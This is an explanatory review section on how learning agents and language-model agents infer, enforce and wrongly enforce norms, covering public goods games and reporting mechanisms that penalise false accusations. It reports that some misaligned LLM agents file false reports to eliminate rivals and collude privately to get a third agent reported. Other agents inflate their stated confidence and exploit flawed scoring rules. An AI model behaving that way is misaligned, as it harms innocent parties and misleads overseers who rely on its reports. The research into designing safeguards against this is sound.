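The more a population cooperated, the lower its combined reward. This can happen because one unjust punishment reduces the combined reward as much as 13 just ones do. Populations in which only partners could punish began with widespread defection and unjust punishment. This gave agents many chances to learn that punishing defectors increased their reward, and they learned to punish almost nobody else. They then punished so rarely that some defection persisted.

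Partner choice had some effect once punishment was profitable. All populations learned to choose cooperators. Where only partners could punish, agents also came to favour those that had punished justly, and cooperation rose slightly, but partner choice slowed learning a little where third parties could punish. The kinds of punishment are not perfectly comparable, because agents could see reputations while playing in the third-party versions but not in the partner-only version. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each version the information that worked best for it. They also assumed that reputations were public, complete and honest, which removes many of the mistakes that are so damaging in reputation models.

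### Inferring norms from what others avoid

An agent could also work out a norm from ordinary behaviour, before anyone punishes. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that do this in a world of apple trees, private territories and a river that needs cleaning. The learner starts with 68 possible rules and considers each unlikely. It assumes the other agents share some set of rules and otherwise pursue their own rewards. If it sees another agent walk past an apple which that agent would normally take, it considers a rule against taking the apple more probable.

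If the learner gives a rule a 5% chance of being real, and each such sighting is twice as likely if the rule exists, nine sightings raise the probability to 96%. Agents that learn by trial and error from sanctions need millions of steps to acquire most of a group's norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners needed only 300, but they also inferred many norms that did not exist. The table shows averages over 13 runs, with a norm counted as learned once its probability reached 95%. The last column is a rough estimate from these averages.

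| Norms the group followed | Recall | Precision | Nonexistent norms inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | About 9 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.18 | About 11 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | About 9 |

Some false norms came from coincidences. The cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the learners never saw anyone move when it was dirtier than that, and they inferred that moving was then forbidden. Other false norms came from overlapping rules, such as duties to clean at 30% and at 40% dirt. The learners update each rule separately, so when one rule explains the behaviour, their belief in the other doesn't fall. They also missed a real norm, giving only a 40% chance to the farmers' duty to pay the cleaners, probably because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

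Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents do not punish, so these mistakes only made the learner more careful than necessary. If the learner enforced every norm it inferred from the group with five norms, about two-thirds of the norms it enforced would be imaginary. Punishing someone for breaking an imaginary norm would be wrongful, like the newcomer's report of a neighbour's laundry, even if the learner saw every act perfectly and applied its rules correctly. A designer could require the learner to be more certain of a norm before punishing violations than before complying with it, because unnecessary caution restricts the learner itself, while wrongful punishment harms others.

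Groups made up only of learners also came to agree on norms, many of them pointless. An agent that was unsure about a rule sometimes tried obeying it, and the others took this as evidence that the rule was real. The bandwagon effect therefore does not require punishment. When older agents died and novices replaced them, a ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived only 50 steps, but duties such as cleaning the river could disappear even when they lived 600. A duty to punish violators might be just as hard to pass on, since novices would see others perform it only when somebody broke a rule.

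### Learning from other people's punishments

Sanctions could correct some of these mistakes. An agent that sees someone go unpunished for moving freely beside a dirty river has reason to doubt the imaginary rule. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that sanctions matter largely because they show everyone who observes or hears of them what is normative. Standard reinforcement learning instead treats a punishment as a number that affects its target.

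*NormGym* tests whether language models can learn in this way. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place where six to ten agents follow an arbitrary hidden norm, such as queueing in a zigzag. A red cross briefly marks any agent that breaks the norm, and at least one of the other agents breaks it during these steps. The newcomer then has to complete new tasks without breaking the norm. The best language model succeeded fully in 55.3% of the tests. Models sometimes corrected themselves after their own violations, but learned little from the violations and punishments of others. Additional training hardly improved this.

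The benchmark measures compliance rather than punishment, but learning mainly from one's own mistakes would also be a weakness in a punisher, because a model that learns this way has to break a norm before it can enforce it. The Classifier Norm Model is better suited to learning from others because its classifier trains on everyone's punishments, although it needs far more experience and a public record of those punishments.

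### Learning whose judgement the group follows

In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) point out that such a record may not exist, because people often criticise one another in private. They propose that an agent should learn which authority the group follows, such as a chief, a court or a council of elders, instead of learning each norm separately. An agent that knows the right authority can look up that authority's judgement on acts it has never seen anyone punish, much as the two buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model could consult a public classification of breaches.

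They tested this with the language model GPT-4 playing a newcomer to a farming village. One or more chieftains announce which fruit to pick, and the villagers criticise anyone who picks the wrong one. The newcomer gives each chieftain a weight and lowers it when that chieftain's judgements don't match the villagers' criticism. For example, suppose there are two chieftains with equal weights, and each mismatch halves a chieftain's weight. If one is wrong three times and the other is never wrong, the first ends up with a ninth of the total weight.

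When the villagers ignored the only chieftain, newcomers with this module almost stopped obeying it in villages with five other residents. Newcomers without the module kept obeying despite the criticism. When there were several chieftains and the villagers followed one of them, newcomers with the module followed the same one at least 90% of the time. Sarkar and colleagues ran only three trials of each setting. The villagers' choices of fruit were also scripted, so no agent had to learn from another that was still learning.

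They measured which fruit the newcomer picked, but not whether it criticised the right people. A sample conversation suggests that these are separate skills. In it, all four villagers pick bananas, as the group expects, but half an hour later two of them complain that others are rushing to pick apples, which none of the four has done.

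## Language models that can fine each other in public goods games

In Sarkar and colleagues' farming village, the language model only had to pick fruit. Other researchers have had language models play the public goods game and pay to fine one another. Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language model starts with habits from its training text, which probably includes descriptions of these experiments, and its weights usually stay fixed between games. It can adapt only to the prompt, the text that the software sends before each decision. A penalty for wrongful punishment therefore can't gradually train away a bad habit, and the main question is whom the model already tends to punish.

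### Choosing a group with or without sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chooses between a group with sanctions and a group without them. It then decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which the software multiplies by 1.6 and divides among that group's members. Members of the sanctioning group each get another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent adds one to another member's payoff as a reward or removes three as a punishment. The agents' numbers change every round, so they can't build reputations or retaliate against a particular agent in later rounds.

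If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them. The others can cancel that gain with six punishment tokens, which reduces the group's total by 24. To cancel it with rewards, they would have to give each of the six contributors 16 tokens, or 96 in all. This would not reduce the group's total, because a reward only moves tokens between members.

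Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the games between January and March 2025. They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They based the design on a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, which is also the source of the human figures. A contribution of five tokens or fewer counts as free-riding.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Free-riding decisions | Punishments per reward |
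|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Near zero in final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
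| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one. Groups of o1-mini drifted towards contributing nothing, and the models often described free-riding as the best way to maximise their own payoff. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly kept to a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens, whatever the others did. Because of the expense, the rows for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, while the other reasoning rows are averages of five runs.

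All the models rewarded more than they punished, whereas people did the reverse. The ratio doesn't show who received the punishments, but the agents' earnings can be used to estimate how much they punished, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't do. Without punishment, agents that contribute *c* tokens on average should earn 40 + 0.6*c* each per round. For Llama that is 51.2, but its agents earned about 47. Rewards can't explain the gap because they don't change the group's total earnings. Each punishment token reduces that total by four, so Llama's agents probably spent about one punishment token each per round. By the same estimate, GPT-4o-mini's agents spent almost two, and GPT-4o's spent almost none.

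No Llama or GPT-4o-mini agents free-rode, so the agents they punished must have contributed at least six tokens, and perhaps often many more. Some may have given 10 when the rest gave 20, so whether the punishment was wrongful depends on how much the group expected each agent to give. Either way, contributions were again high while agents punished others that had not free-ridden.

The threat of punishment probably wasn't what kept Llama contributing. When the researchers cut the effect of a punishment token from three to one, Llama's average contribution barely changed, from 18.7 to 18.8. This was a single run, but it suggests that Llama's tendency to contribute predated the game and didn't depend on sanctions.

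### Reluctant in one game, severe in another

In *Outraged AI* (2025), language models acted as third parties who could pay to punish someone for dividing 30 tokens unfairly. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, stayed about as high up to 20–10, and depended less on the price than people's did. A model that treats 16–14 as a violation applies a stricter rule than most people would, so most people would think it punishes many innocent people, even though it makes no mistake about how the tokens were divided.

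DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini appear in both studies. The results probably differ partly because the public goods game offered rewards as an alternative to punishment, whereas a third-party game typically offers a choice between punishing and doing nothing. The severity of punishment also varies between experiments. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) used a similar game with five models and judged that several behaved much like people.

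In another game, from *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), one agent is a manager who alone sees what each worker contributes and can pay to punish or reward. The researchers counted sanctions in six pairings, each with a manager from one model family and four workers from another, and found none. Workers running Alibaba's Qwen Plus contributed nothing in 5% to 9% of their decisions, so their managers, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 3 and GPT-4o, left roughly 8 to 14 refusals unpunished out of 160 decisions in each pairing. The prompt told agents to maximise their own earnings, and punishing would have reduced the manager's. The counts show that managers missed violations, but not whom they would have punished. In other parts of the study managers did punish, and Grok relied on punishment alone to enforce contributions, but the paper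 gives no measure of whom they punished.

### Measuring whom the models punish

In the June 2026 working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo directly measured which players language models punish. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from 2024, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of a model played the ten-round game of Herrmann and colleagues. After seeing the contributions, each agent could assign up to 10 points to every other agent. Each point took one token from the punisher and three from the target, who did not learn who had assigned it.

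Teo summarised the targeting by fitting a straight line,

*P* = *a* + *bC*,

where *C* is what an agent contributed and *P* is how much punishment it received. The slope *b* is the extra punishment that goes with each extra token contributed. It does the same job as the difference in punishment rates when compliance is a matter of degree. A negative slope means that low contributors receive more punishment, which gives agents a reason to contribute. A positive slope means that high contributors receive more, as in human antisocial punishment.

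| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 | Punishment received and then sent (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
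| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Punishment didn't raise contributions at any size, whereas in the human data it raised last-round contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. Three of the six models punished high contributors more. With a slope of 0.62, an agent that contributes 15 tokens can expect 6.2 more units of punishment than one that contributes 5. If the units are points, an agent loses 0.6 tokens in the game itself and another 1.86 in punishment for each extra token it contributes.

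Poor targeting explains only part of the failure. The 3-billion model punished high and low contributors alike, and its contributions fell more than any other model's. But the 32-billion model punished low contributors more, and its agents still didn't contribute more. If its slope is also measured in punishment points, each extra token contributed spared an agent 0.75 tokens of punishment, more than the 0.6 tokens lost by contributing it. If the slope is measured in tokens removed, the saving covers less than half of that loss. Teo argues that these models retrieve a habit for the type of game and don't revise it as the game goes on. Human contributions without punishment fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size. Agents like these would not respond much even to well-targeted fines.

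The slope can also be misleading. Suppose that in one group the members who give 4 and 6 tokens receive 1 and 0 units of punishment, and in another the members who give 14 and 16 receive 5 and 4. In both groups the lower contributor is punished more, but a single line fitted to all four points has a slope of 0.37, because the more generous group also punishes more. A similar effect could explain why the 7-billion model's slope is −0.54 in round 1 and 0.54 over the whole game, if contributions and punishment both rose with time. Calculating the slope within each group and round would avoid this problem.

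Teo presents the targeting result as secondary and in need of replication because the slope changes direction with model size and varies substantially with the wording. The software also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number in a model's answer, so the true amounts of punishment may be higher.

### Why retaliation doesn't fit

Revenge is the usual explanation for antisocial punishment by people. If it also explained the models' behaviour, agents that were punished more in one round would punish more in the next. The correlations between the two, shown in the last column of the table, lie between −0.13 and 0.12, and even the strongest would account for less than 2% of the variation in how much agents punished.

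However, the prompts may have ruled out retaliation. The punishment prompt that Teo publishes lists only the current round's contributions, not earlier rounds or any punishment the agent has received. If all the prompts in the game had this form, an agent deciding whom to punish wouldn't have known that it had been punished, and a correlation near zero would follow from the design.

The first round is stronger evidence because nobody has yet been punished. The 1.5-billion and 14-billion models already punished high contributors heavily in that round, with slopes above 1, so revenge can't be the cause in those two models. The 7-billion model punished low contributors in round 1, so its later behaviour needs another explanation.

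Teo suggests that the models reflexively pick out the most conspicuous contributor. They might also misunderstand the task. A small model given three contributions and asked for points may give the most to the biggest contributor, as if it were awarding marks. Researchers could check this by running the same game with points that add tokens. A model that gave the same numbers would be ignoring what the points do, so its fines would be closer to a mistake than to malice.

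### One sanction under four names

Models learn from text, so the word "punishment" might itself affect how they play. Teo tested the same sanction under four names, with identical payoffs. The deduction column repeats the figures from the table above for contributions with punishment.

| Parameters (billions) | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
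| 7 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

The harshest word, "punishment", went with the highest contributions at three of the four sizes and the lowest at the other. Teo concludes that the sanction's economic cost, not the connotations of its name, lowers cooperation.

The figures support the narrower conclusion that contributions don't follow the emotional force of the word. The sanction's name still made a large difference. At 14 billion parameters, contributions were 4.8 tokens lower under "points" than under "punishment", more than twice the fall that came with adding the sanction. At 7 billion, contributions under "fee" ended slightly higher than in the game without sanctions. The table shows only contributions, but Teo remarks that the slope also changed with the wording, so an experiment with a single label can't establish whom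 a model tends to punish.

### Moralists at the dinner table

In these games, models could punish contributors and free riders, but nobody asked them to punish leniency. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, did so in a preliminary version of Boyd and Richerson's model. Eight agents running Llama-3-70B dine in two groups of four and split the bill. Each orders either a budget meal or a premium one that it prefers, and ordering the premium meal counts as defecting. The agents then decide whom to scold. Each prompt contains one of four strategies:

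- A moralist orders the budget meal and punishes defectors, those who fail to punish them, and those who fail to punish the lenient.
- A cooperator-punisher orders the budget meal and punishes only defectors.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the budget meal and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the premium meal until someone punishes it, then switches to the budget meal for good. It never punishes.

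Moralists can therefore punish a cooperator-punisher that has scolded every defector, because it spared the easy-going diner.

After each meal, an agent compares its payoff *π*ₐ with the payoff *π*ᵦ of a randomly chosen agent, and copies that agent's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*π*ₐ − *π*ᵦ)).

The probability is 0.88 if the other agent is ahead by 2 and 0.5 if they are level. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten meals each.

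| Starting population | Model sets the size of the penalties | Target loses 3, punisher loses 1 | Target loses 6, punisher loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moralists, 2 punishers, 1 easy-going, 2 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators took over by the second meal | Moralists and punishers remained | Moralists took over quickly |
| 2 moralists, 2 punishers, 1 easy-going, 3 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators dominated | Moralists took over | Moralists and punishers remained |

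When the researchers let the model choose the size of the penalties, it apparently chose penalties too small to make defecting unprofitable. With explicit penalties, the reluctant cooperators disappeared, which agrees with Boyd and Richerson. The takeovers by moralists are weaker evidence because they could easily be due to luck. Once only moralists and cooperator-punishers remain, nobody defects and the two strategies earn the same, so agents copy one another at random, and in a population of eight this can easily lead to one strategy taking over.

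Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that the models always ordered as their strategy required and punished the right targets very reliably. This shows that a language model can carry out a metanorm written for it, but not that models would adopt one unprompted, because the researchers supplied the strategies and used a formula to determine how they spread. The agents also saw every order correctly and enforced a useful rule. The study did not test the more worrying part of Boyd and Richerson's result, that moralists can stabilise a harmful rule. Telling the agents that the premium meal is the norm would test this. The researchers call for longer runs, other models and statistical tests.

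*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) explored whether metanorms could emerge from discussion among agents. More recent evidence suggests that models don't readily propose even ordinary punishment by peers. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for their own societies in 30 runs across three environments. They never proposed that members give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. When they proposed penalties, they always left the software or an overseer to impose them. By contrast, an evolutionary search over rules produced one that required peer punishment.

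Models also seem to mispredict how people respond to norm violations. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict the responses of violators and observers, and warns that models may overstate punishment and understate tolerance and restraint. Given the option, a model with this bias might penalise leniency more than human laboratory subjects do.

### What newer models may have changed

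The finding that reasoning models free-ride is the most likely to be out of date, because it comes from the older models o1 and o3-mini. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the newer reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated far more with generous partners (an average of 91.2) than with extortionate ones (17.7). An agent that always tried to free-ride would have exploited both. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted in one setting as if it were maximising its and its partner's combined credits, even if this led to its own discontinuation.

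Not all the evidence supports this. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which cooperation varied 48-fold among 25 models, and models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end. Cooperating with a single partner also differs from contributing to a shared pot, where an agent can't withhold its contribution from a free rider without withholding it from everyone else.

Teo tested small models from 2024, and the largest already targeted low contributors. Larger and newer models may do so more consistently, but they could still apply a poor standard or believe a false report. The players in these public goods games always saw true contributions, and no rule penalised an agent specifically for fining a contributor. Repeating Grechenig and colleagues' experiment with current models, with and without such a penalty, would show whether they demand better evidence before they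 punish or just punish less.

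## Reporting systems that penalise false accusations

In the public goods games, each model fined the others directly, and nobody reviewed its reasons. On online platforms, a user usually files a report and the platform decides whether to act on it. Wrongful punishment then begins with a false accusation, and the platform can reject the accusation and penalise the accuser. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built three simulated platforms for language-model agents and compared five ways of handling the agents' reports.

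### Three platforms and a judge

In the advertising market, each agent writes posts to promote a product. Every round, 64 simulated users look at all the posts, and each picks a favourite or none. An agent's reward is the number of users who pick its post. In the chatbot contest, the software pairs agents at random and gives both the same request. Five simulated users vote for the better answer, and the winner earns one point. In the fishery, agents share a lake of 3,000 fish. Each can take up to 100 fish per round, and the fishery collapses permanently if fewer than 100 remain.

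Each platform has written norms, which Ye and Steinhardt adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. Agents can report as many others as they like each round, giving a reason for each report. They neither gain nor lose anything by reporting, although Ye and Steinhardt tell them all that they are responsible for reporting violations.

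Half the agents in each population are "good" and half are "bad". In the main version, the bad agents are copies of a Qwen3 model that Ye and Steinhardt trained on bad advice and insecure computer code, neither of which involves reporting. In three other versions, they gave the bad agents a prompt instead. One prompt tells the agent to win at any cost, another also hints that it could use enforcement to remove rivals, and the last tells it to do this by filing reports. Each simulation lasts up to 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt ran every setting with eight random seeds.

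The language model GPT-5 mini labels each agent as innocent or a violator. It reads the agent's recent output, including its reasoning, and one clear violation in any round makes the agent a violator for the whole simulation. A more expensive judge agreed with these labels for 88.8% of agents in the advertising market, 80.8% in the chatbot contest and 81.5% in the fishery. Most disagreements were over violators that GPT-5 mini had missed. In the fishery, GPT-5 mini labelled 218 agents innocent, but the more expensive judge found violations by 81 of them.

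Ye and Steinhardt conclude that their figures understate how many agents broke the norms. The missed violations could also make the false positive rate look too high, because some of the "innocent" agents that a mechanism removed may have been violators. The labels also apply to agents rather than to individual accusations, so if an agent broke a norm in round 2 and a rival had it removed in round 5 with an invented complaint, the removal counts as correct.

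### When a report is enough for removal

The simplest mechanism, Naive, removes any agent that another agent reports. In the advertising market and the chatbot contest, Naive removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones, because the bad agents filed mostly false reports. Some bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting sellers of similar products to reduce competition. In the fishery, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they trained a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, in the same way.

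The fishery may be different because of its payoffs. An advertiser benefits from the removal of any popular rival, honest or not, because the rival's users become available. In the fishery, the benefit of removing an agent depends on how much it was taking. The lake regrows at most 225 fish per round, so removing an agent that takes 100 fish protects almost half of the regrowth, while removing one that takes 10 protects very little. Agents therefore usually gain the most by removing those that overfish.

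But the agents don't seem to have calculated these gains closely. With 16 advertisers, each gets an average of 4 picks from the 64 users, and removing one rival raises this to 4.27. With 64 advertisers, the average rises only from 1 to 1.02. Yet the rate of false reports stayed about the same with 16, 32 or 64 agents. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that abuse may be worthwhile whenever it is available, or that current models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust to the level of competition. In the fishery, bad agents prompted to win at any cost made Naive slightly worse than random removal, although the payoffs had not changed.

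The prompts may also have contributed to the result in the chatbot contest. Agents in early trials rarely reported anyone, so Ye and Steinhardt told all of them to think about improving their leaderboard position and about whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Pairing these instructions could encourage an agent to connect them. The advertising market had no reminder about rankings, so its result is better evidence that the bad agents came up with the misuse themselves.

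### Checking the report and removing the accuser

The second mechanism, Checked, sends every report to a verifier before acting. The verifier is Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on every report. It receives the norms, the accuser's reason and the target's actions over the last three rounds, but not the target's private reasoning. It outputs 0, 0.5 or 1, and only a 1 leads to removal. This spares many innocent agents, but an accuser whose report fails can file another in the next round without penalty.

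Backfire adds a penalty for wrongful punishment: if the verifier rejects a report, the system removes the accuser. This is the harshest second-order sanction in the study, and it treats an honest mistake the same as a campaign of false reports. It also punishes accusers for the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier wrongly rejected 20% of true reports, an honest agent that filed five of them would have a 67% chance of removal.

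Backfire also gives a cautious agent little reason to report. Under the earlier formula for the punishment threshold, an agent that gains nothing from a correct report and faces any fine for a wrong one should report only when it is completely certain. Honest accusers in the fishery would then be the first to stop reporting, since they have no competitive motive to take the risk.

### A score for each accuser

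The other two mechanisms give each agent a reliability score based on its past reports. In RepVote, an agent with *v* valid reports and *f* false ones has a score of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

Every agent therefore starts at 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. This starting record prevents a single report from deciding the agent's score.

When an agent reports a target, the software adds the accuser's score to the target's suspicion total. The verifier checks the target only once the total reaches 2/3. The software then updates the record of every contributing accuser and resets the total. A new agent can trigger a check alone, but an agent with a score of 0.4 needs another accuser's support or has to report the target again. False reports therefore reduce an agent's power to accuse, but they never lead directly to its removal.

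RepVote treats valid and false reports equally, so an agent can make up for a false report with two valid ones. To make this harder, EscRepVote counts the first false report three times, the second six times and the third nine times. The score becomes

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3*f*(*f* + 1)/2).

The table follows one agent through six reports, assuming that the verifier eventually checks each one.

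| Report | Verdict | Score under RepVote | Score under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | Valid | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | False | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 3 | Valid | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Valid | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 5 | False | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 6 | Valid | 0.67 | 0.38 |

Under RepVote, the agent is back where it started. Under EscRepVote, it needs 14 more valid reports, without making another mistake, to return to 0.67.

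Counting every false report three times, without escalation, would be simpler, but the score of an agent that is wrong half the time would then settle at 0.25, and further false reports at that rate would barely lower it. Ye and Steinhardt calculate that, out of 300 reports, an agent can file up to 100 false ones under RepVote without its score falling below the starting level, compared with 42 under the simple triple penalty and 9 with escalation.

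Escalation is much harder on honest agents that file many reports. Suppose an agent is wrong one time in ten. With the triple penalty alone, its score would approach 0.75, well above the level needed to trigger a check. Under EscRepVote, its score falls back to 0.67 after 20 reports and to 0.36 after 100, although its accuracy hasn't changed. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the score eventually falls to zero for any agent whose share of false reports stays above zero. They present this as protection against agents that mix true and false reports, but it would also silence a diligent agent with a small error rate. This problem has little time to develop in simulations of 15 rounds. A longer-running system would need to stop counting old mistakes after a time.

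Combining several accusers' scores is like a weighted version of the quorum in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model, so it too is useful only if the accusers judge independently. Some bad agents in the advertising market sent private messages asking others to report a third agent.

### How the five mechanisms compare

Ye and Steinhardt track the shares of violators (the true positive rate) and compliant agents (the false positive rate) that each mechanism has removed over the rounds. They plot the first against the second and divide the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give over the same range. A score of 1 means the mechanism does no better than chance. If the two rates rise in proportion, the score is their ratio, so a mechanism that ends up removing 40% of violators and 10% of compliant agents scores 4.

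| Platform and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, trained | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Advertising, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Advertising, hint of abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Advertising, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, trained | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
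| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint of abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, trained | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint of abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

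Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote because it is the most consistent. It comes first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and always does clearly better than chance. Backfire comes first slightly more often, in five settings to EscRepVote's four. It is strongest when the prompt encourages agents to abuse reports, because the false reports reveal who the bad agents are. It is weakest against the trained chatbots, where it removes good agents faster than bad ones. A designer who knows that false reports will come mainly from hostile agents could reasonably choose Backfire, but EscRepVote is safer when the designer doesn't know what kind of agents to expect.

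In the advertising market with the prompt to win at any cost, EscRepVote removed about half as many compliant agents as Backfire while catching a similar share of violators. However, Checked, which has no penalty for false reports, scored slightly higher than EscRepVote in the same setting. The comparison therefore supports a mild penalty over a harsh one, but it doesn't show that a penalty was better than checking the reports without one.

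Small gaps in the table probably mean little. In a separate test of the penalty's size, Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote with the same settings but only four seeds. Its score was 3.40 instead of 2.76 against the trained advertisers, and 3.13 instead of 3.93 against the chatbots told to win. This test also gives only moderate support for counting false reports three times. That weight did best in six of nine settings, but a weight of five or seven did better in the other three, sometimes by a wide margin.

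A high score also doesn't guarantee a strong reason to comply. A mechanism that removes 40% of violators and 10% of compliant agents scores 4, and so does one that removes 4% and 1%. Breaking the norm raises an agent's chance of removal by 30 percentage points under the first mechanism and 3 under the second, so an agent that understood the odds would have ten times as much to lose under the first.

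Reliability scores can also reduce checking, because the verifier spends less time on accusers with poor records. EscRepVote used less of the verifier's computation than Checked in eight of the 12 settings. It used more in the other four, up to 71% more when advertisers were instructed to abuse reports.

### Better reports or fewer that count

A penalty for false accusations could work by making agents more careful or by making careless agents less influential. Ye and Steinhardt write that RepVote deters abuse, but their experiment is much better suited to showing that agents lose influence, because they trained no agent under any of the penalties. The bad agents were trained earlier, on other tasks, and their weights stayed fixed during the simulations.

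The agents also had little chance to adapt within a simulation. In their published instructions, Ye and Steinhardt warn agents that a report may get its target banned, but don't mention any penalty for the accuser. Each round, agents see which agents are banned, but not who reported whom or which reports the verifier rejected. An agent whose score has fallen to 0.33 has no direct way of knowing it. Under Backfire, a false accuser is removed, so it can't apply the lesson. The better results therefore probably come from ignoring or removing unreliable accusers, not from agents learning to accuse more accurately.

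Filtering is still valuable because it protects innocent agents even if the accusers never change, but it depends on the verifier. If Qwen3-0.6B always misses some kind of violation, agents that report it will lose influence, and their later reports of other violations will count for less. A penalty that made agents learn would also depend on the verifier, since they would learn to report what it recognises.

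Language models can respond to a penalty without training if they know the rule. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with groups of six agents that stated how confident they were in their own contributions. A coordinator selected the two contributions with the highest stated confidence. When the agents knew that selection brought a reward, they raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a scoring rule that penalised inaccurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.07.

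About half of the agents that could get selected by exaggerating still did so. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so it is very small for a small exaggeration, while selection brings the whole reward at once. With a penalty weight of 1, overstating confidence by 0.1 adds an average penalty of only 0.01, so any larger reward makes it worthwhile.

Zhou and colleagues then gave agents a tool that showed the expected payoff of each answer. Under the same flawed rule, agents' answers moved contributions across the selection cutoff in 75.3% of cases. When they changed the payments to cancel the reward for being selected, the share fell to about 2%, and to under 1% in a version that also charged agents for displacing others. Telling agents about a penalty can therefore make them more honest, but if the penalty is badly designed, it can also help them exploit it.

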